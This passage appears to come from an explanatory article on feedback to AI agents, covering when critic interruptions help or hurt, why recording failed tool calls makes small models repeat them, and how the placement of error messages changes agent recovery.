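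Here p is 0.42, r is 7/42 = 0.167 and d is 11/58 = 0.190, so the change is 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04. Interruptions help only if p is greater than d/(r + d), which is 0.53 here. An agent that reacted the same way but failed 60% of its tasks would gain from the interruptions.

Most of the harm came from interrupting answers that were already right. For example, the correct answer to one question was "Gweilo", a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without interruptions, the agent gave this answer immediately. After three interruptions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling. MiniMax-M2.1 often used up its steps without answering, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

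A high AUROC doesn't prevent this, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how many false alarms it raises at a given threshold. In the run above, 78 of the 100 tasks had at least three interruptions. Qwen alone would have failed only 42 tasks, so it would have got at least 36 of those 78 right.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to interruptions matters more than the critic's accuracy. In a separate comparison, Qwen succeeded on 49% of tasks when interrupted at random and 51% when interrupted equally often by the critic. They also estimate that a perfect critic, which interrupted only tasks that would otherwise fail, would raise success by just 7.7 points for Qwen and 4.0 for MiniMax. But undoing steps on the real critic's advice lowered MiniMax's success rate by about 26 points. A perfect critic would avoid that loss, so better prediction would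 help MiniMax a great deal.

The researchers' figures for individual models warrant some caution. They write that MiniMax loses 7.3 tasks for each one it recovers, but their table of counts lists 62 disrupted tasks and 61 recovered ones.

Interruptions helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where agents usually fail. In a trial with 50 tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which put the threshold at 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%. Qwen failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

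### Repeating the call that failed

Agents also get feedback from the tools they use. An agent looking up a colleague's address might write `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')` when the tool is called `find_contact`. The software normally adds the failed call and an error message to the transcript, which the agent's model reads before it writes the next call. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the failed call.

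In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that recording a failed tool call in the transcript made models more likely to repeat it. This happened with all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan gave each model a task in a simulated office with twelve tools and a failed call made by altering a correct one. With four possible calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the transcript recorded the failure.

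The failure record contains both the text of the call and a report that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also had the software answer the same call with an acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. The table shows the average change in the natural log of the probability that the model writes the failed call again.

| What the transcript contains | Change from before the attempt |
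|---|---|
| The failed call and a neutral acknowledgement | +14.5 |
| The failed call and the error message | +17.4 |

The presence of the text therefore accounts for 83% (14.5/17.4) of the increase. The error message added the rest, although it should have lowered the probability. In a second test, where three of the models had to repair faulty programs, the error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but having that program's text in the transcript had a far larger effect.

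Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because the correct call usually shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 on average, much less than the failed call's.

A model doesn't always repeat a failed call that has become more probable. Gumaan checked what each model would write if it always chose the most probable next token. On average, the models repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

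The probability of repetition hardly changed when the error message named the argument the model should have used, or when the instructions told the model not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase in repetition. These results differ from those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, whose larger models fixed more errors when comments were more detailed, but Gumaan measured only the chance of repeating a mistake.

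Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks by itself, with up to six steps for each.

| What happened after a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript kept the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaced the call | 16% | 33% |
| Software blocked the exact text of the call | 8% | 42% |
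| Software deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition. It gave the model exactly the same text as before, and a model that always chooses the most probable token will write the same call again. Choosing tokens with some randomness would weaken this effect.

The two methods that worked best against repetition did not increase the number of tasks solved. When Gumaan's software blocked a failed call, for instance, the agent added pieces of the error message to the call and tried again. The agent also often wrote ordinary sentences when it should have called a tool, and removing repetition doesn't fix that. With the instruction not to repeat calls, the agent solved four more of the 24 tasks, although the instruction had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan does not claim to know why.

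### Larger models and the placement of an error

Gumaan did not test models above 1.7 billion parameters because the study ran on a laptop without a graphics processor. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models. A trend line fitted to all six models suggests that the effect would disappear at 37.6 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

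Larger models can have almost the opposite problem and fail to repeat a call even when they should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in 37% of cases or fewer, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 98%. The main tests don't compare the probability of a call before and after it fails, so they can't show whether Gumaan's effect disappears.

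The location of the error message made a large difference. When software deleted the failed exchange and reported the error in a note beside the user's request, the same five models almost always acted correctly after temporary faults and errors they could fix by changing the call.

The same method backfired with Llama-3.3-70B when the agent lacked permission and should have stopped. With an ordinary error message, the model stopped 95% of the time. When software deleted the failed exchange and put a note beside the user's earlier request, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note said that retrying would not help. When software kept the exchange and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. An evaluator's clear correction could therefore fail because of where the software put it.

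Woo and colleagues built this last arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software recognised errors by their wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of them. An alternative that was always given the kind of fault did 16.8 points better for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones, even though it put its advice in the tool's output, where advice had generally worked less well. On another test, neither method had a measurable effect.

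### When a correction is worth delivering

A better signal can help only if the agent can use it, and an interruption must also save more answers than it spoils. Suppose the shop adds a program that questions the agent's draft replies. The agent gets 30% of replies wrong, and the questions lead it to correct half of those but to spoil 10% of the right ones. The success rate rises by

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8 points.

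If the shop then switches to a model that gets only 10% of replies wrong but reacts in the same way, the change is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.04. The same questions now lower accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the shop might not notice, because the new model would still do better than the old one.

More specific questions might not reverse the loss. Even if they raised the share of wrong replies the agent corrects from 50% to 80%, the shop would still lose 1 point. If the shop instead halved the share of right replies the agent spoils, it would gain half a point. When an agent is usually right, avoiding needless interruptions can matter more than improving the notes.

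Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before turning interruptions on. That many tasks is enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but not to detect a modest benefit. In the shop's original case, a trial with 50 replies would measure the 8-point gain with a standard error of about 6.5 points.

Changing an agent's instructions only after it has finished a task avoids disrupting that task, but the new instructions can still cause failures in conversations that used to succeed. Lin and colleagues' method keeps the better of two new versions even if both are worse than the old one. Including the old instructions in the comparison would let the shop keep them when both new versions are worse.
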